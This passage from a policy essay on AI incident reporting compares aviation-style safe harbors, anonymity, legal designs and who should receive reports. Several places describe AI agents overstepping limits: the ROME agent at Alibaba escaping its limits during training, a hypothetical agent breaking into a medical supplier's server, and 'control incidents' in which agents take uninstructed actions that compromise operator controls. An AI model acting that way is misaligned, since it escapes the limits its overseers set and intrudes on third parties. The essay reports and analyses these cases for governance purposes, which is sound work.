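Flores raised a further objection to borrowing from aviation. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without a report from its pilot, but nobody outside an AI company can see what its models do. Pilots report to NASA partly because radar may already have recorded their mistakes. A developer whose agent misbehaves unnoticed has little to fear, so a promise of leniency gives it little reason to report. Similarly, in the airline model, a use restriction without a penalty for silence gave the company no financial reason to report.

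Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists. Governments could do better by requiring companies to keep detailed logs and letting auditors inspect them. An agent's harness is the software that runs it and can monitor everything it does. Justin Boitano, another Nvidia executive, compares the harness to a flight recorder. But investigators normally consult a flight recorder after learning of an accident, so to catch near misses, someone would have to check the logs routinely, as airlines do with flight data.

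Even the developer can misread an incident. Flores gives the example of ROME, an AI agent at Alibaba that escaped its limits during training. A cloud firewall detected the activity, and the team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records.

Anonymity would protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot who reports to NASA. NASA can hide one pilot among the thousands who report each month, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. An official who reads that an unreleased model escaped during a cybersecurity test could guess the right company one time in five, and the date or a technical detail would often identify it.

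*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narratives with categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports, and acknowledges that this loses detail. With five companies, the categories might have to be so broad that nobody could learn much from them. NASA's analysts found the problems at Teterboro by reading pilots' own accounts.

Anonymity would be easier if many more organisations reported. Matias and Zhang say that developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and they want incident reporting to extend beyond frontier models. A hospital or bank that uses an agent could probably report a failure anonymously. However, it might know little about why the model behaved as it did, and if the report named the model, the developer would still be easy to identify.

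AI development has no settled standard of care. Just culture compares a person's conduct with what their training and experience should have taught them. For pilots, checklists, licences and decades of court decisions help set that standard. Eastland reports that few legal precedents establish how careful companies must be when they develop AI tools. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the law has not settled whether developers must keep their models from contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

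An exception for gross negligence is hard to apply without a standard. Experts might disagree, for example, about whether testing a hacking agent on a computer with any path to the internet is reckless or ordinary practice. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices, including tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis, which courts may eventually use as a benchmark. Hoefer expects incident reports themselves to help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. But lawmakers would then need the reports to develop the same standard they use to decide which reports to protect.

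A law could avoid some of this difficulty by using a test based on what the company knew. If the company had seen the same failure before, or had consciously ignored its own safety rules, a court wouldn't need to decide what a competent developer would have done.

**In an AI incident, the model may commit the act.** The Teterboro pilot climbed too early, and whether the FAA treats that as a mistake depends on the pilot's state of mind. When an AI agent breaks into a server, the break-in may look deliberate even if no person intended it. According to Fischer and Presta, the main US hacking law is hard to apply when an AI system acts by itself, because it requires proof of intentional access without authorisation. In some cases, therefore, there may be no violation for a regulator to waive.

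The agencies' October guidance defines a "control incident" without reference to intent. As Hoefer explains it, one occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Actions that an attacker directs, for instance through hidden instructions, don't count. SAFE's draft also requires reports regardless of intent, even if the agent believed its environment was simulated.

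To decide whether a report deserves protection, officials would have to examine human decisions, such as who gave the model internet access and who decided that a test was unnecessary. Logs can show what the model did, often in more detail than any witness could, but they may not show why an engineer thought the test was unnecessary. The engineer has to explain that, which is a strong reason to protect employees even if the company gets no protection.

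AI incidents also differ from pilot errors because a flaw in a model can appear wherever people use it, while a pilot's slip affects one flight. In this respect, an AI incident may be more like a defect in a type of aircraft. The FAA's disclosure program excludes companies that must report such defects under other rules, so aviation offers less protection for the reports that may be most comparable to AI incident reports.

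### One incident under four designs

Suppose a developer's legally binding safety framework requires a containment test before an agent gets internet access. An engineer skips the test because he honestly but mistakenly believes that a test of the previous version was enough. The agent then enters a medical supplier's server, looks through a list of files and leaves. It causes no harm, and the supplier notices nothing. The engineer later finds the intrusion in the logs and tells a manager, and the company reports it to the regulator.

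The table compares four possible laws. The waiver is modelled loosely on the FAA's program for airlines, and the employee protection on European aviation law. The ban comes from Moran's bill, which would bar courts and governments from using a report against the developer that filed it.

| Design | What the regulator may do | What the employer may do | What the supplier may do |
|---|---|---|---|
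| No use limit | Fine the company for the skipped test, using the report as evidence or as a lead | Discipline or dismiss the engineer, subject to ordinary employment law | Sue the company and ask a court for the report |
| Waiver conditional on prompt repair | Find a violation but impose no fine if the company makes an agreed fix on time; otherwise use the report to fine it | The same as with no use limit | The same as with no use limit |
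| Moran's ban | Use the report to address a danger or enforce the reporting duty, but not to fine the company for the skipped test; fine it for the test on independent evidence | The same as with no use limit | Sue using independent evidence, but not obtain or use the report |
| Protection for employees only | Fine the company using the report, but not punish the engineer for the honest mistake | Retrain the engineer or change their tasks for safety reasons, but not punish them for what they reported | Sue the company and ask a court for the report |

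The supplier might have a weak case under any of these designs, because it has suffered no obvious loss beyond the cost of checking its systems. It also can't sue over an entry it never hears about. SAFE would require members to notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Lawmakers could also make notification a condition of protection, so that a company couldn't earn leniency from the regulator without telling the supplier.

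With no limit on how reports can be used, the engineer has a reason to hide the entry from the company, and the company has a reason to hide it from the regulator. The conditional waiver removes much of the company's reason but leaves the engineer exposed. With only the employee protection, the engineer could tell a manager about the problem more safely, but the manager might still decide not to report it because the company would be exposed. Combining the two would protect both the engineer's report to the company and the company's report to the regulator.

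Moran's ban gives the company more certainty than the waiver does, because the company doesn't have to convince an official that the repair is good enough. Without that check, the ban does less to ensure that anyone makes the repair.

Now suppose a manager told the engineer to skip the test to meet a launch date. A waiver like the FAA's would no longer apply, because the violation was intentional. European-style protection would not cover the manager either. But Moran's ban has no exception for deliberate violations, so it would still keep the report out of any case against the company.

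If the agent had instead deleted the supplier's files, the choice of design would matter much more to the supplier. The supplier could seek the report under three of the designs, but under Moran's ban it would have to rely on the company's ordinary records.

### Who should receive the reports?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite choices. For example, people may not volunteer information to an agency that can fine them. They suggest governments may need separate systems.

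CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a mix of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. That agency could obtain its own evidence, so regulators and victims would depend less on what the company admitted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) recommends a federal hub for voluntary reports, which would also help the government develop standards.

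SAFE would leave the reports with an industry body and admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina objects that SAFE has no neutral public body like NASA. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks but wouldn't have the final say on publication.

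A federal agency may not be neutral either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Companies might be less frank if they thought political officials would read their reports. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews lessons from other industries, warns that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It draws on a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to separate AI incident reporting from liability, as in aviation.

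However, a neutral body may lack the power to act on reports. Arnold and Llerena argue that information is only as valuable as the actions it informs, and that a report is of little use to an agency with limited authority. A neutral body would need to pass warnings of urgent dangers to someone who can act on them. Because there are so few developers, the recipient would often know which company a warning came from, so confidentiality alone wouldn't protect that company.

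### Should the law bar derivative use?

A ban only on direct use of a report would still let an official use the report to find the logs that prove the violation. Better logs make this easier, so if developers preserved more data, as GovAI recommends, the ban would give them almost no protection unless it also covered derivative use.

A broad ban on using reports to punish those who file them could let a company escape a fine for problems the regulator would have found anyway. A company that expects an investigation could file a long report about everything that might interest the authorities, then claim that all later evidence came from it.

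The regulator could guard against this by keeping a dated record of what it already knew and assigning enforcement to staff who hadn't seen the report. It would then be fair to make the regulator prove its evidence was independent. Lawmakers could also limit the ban to the near miss the company described. Routine audits would help too, since an auditor who found the skipped test during one would be an independent source.

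### What conduct should fall outside?

Deliberate violations and false reports are the clearest candidates for exclusion from protection. Fines can deter deliberate choices, such as switching off monitoring to save money. Authorities also have little reason to protect a company that leaves the worst part of an incident out of its report, as Cruise did.

Failure to repair should also end the protection, for the same reason as in the hospital example. It is less clear whether a repeat of the same failure should end it, because the first fix may have been a reasonable attempt that didn't work. An AI regulator could compare the root causes of the two failures, as the FAA does, but only if companies had to explain them.

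Incidents that seriously hurt someone are probably best treated separately, because they are harder to hide and the victims have a strong claim to know what happened. The regulator could still consider prompt reporting when setting a fine. Moran's bill already requires the Commerce Department to consider a company's good-faith efforts when it sets a penalty for breaking the reporting rules.

Gross negligence is the hardest exclusion to write. Without it, a company could keep its protection after extreme carelessness. But if the law doesn't define the term, a cautious lawyer may advise the company that almost any failure could qualify. A list of examples would help, such as giving an agent access to live systems after a warning that its containment had failed.

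### Should the protection expire?

GovAI proposes a trial, which implies that governments would review the protection before making it permanent. A trial makes sense when nobody knows whether the protection works. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reports that in November the White House's task force also recommended temporary leniency, for 12 months and possibly longer.

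If a company's old reports lose their protection when a trial program ends, the company has reason to stop reporting frankly long before then. The FAA's rule on routine flight data is a better model because an airline keeps protection for data it collected before the agency withdrew its approval. The same principle would let a government close the program to new reports while keeping its promise to protect earlier ones.

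EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information was close to expiring when the task force met. A company is unlikely to build its reporting procedures around a protection that may expire within weeks. A protection lasting two or three years would give engineers time to learn how officials treat the first reports.

To keep companies involved during that time, IAPS suggests that each developer pay a deposit before joining the reporting system and get it back in stages as it takes part in good faith. A trial could combine the deposit with a safe harbor, though it would then be harder to tell which one had worked. To find out whether either did, officials would have to compare the reports with an independent sample of the companies' logs and see what share of near misses had been reported.
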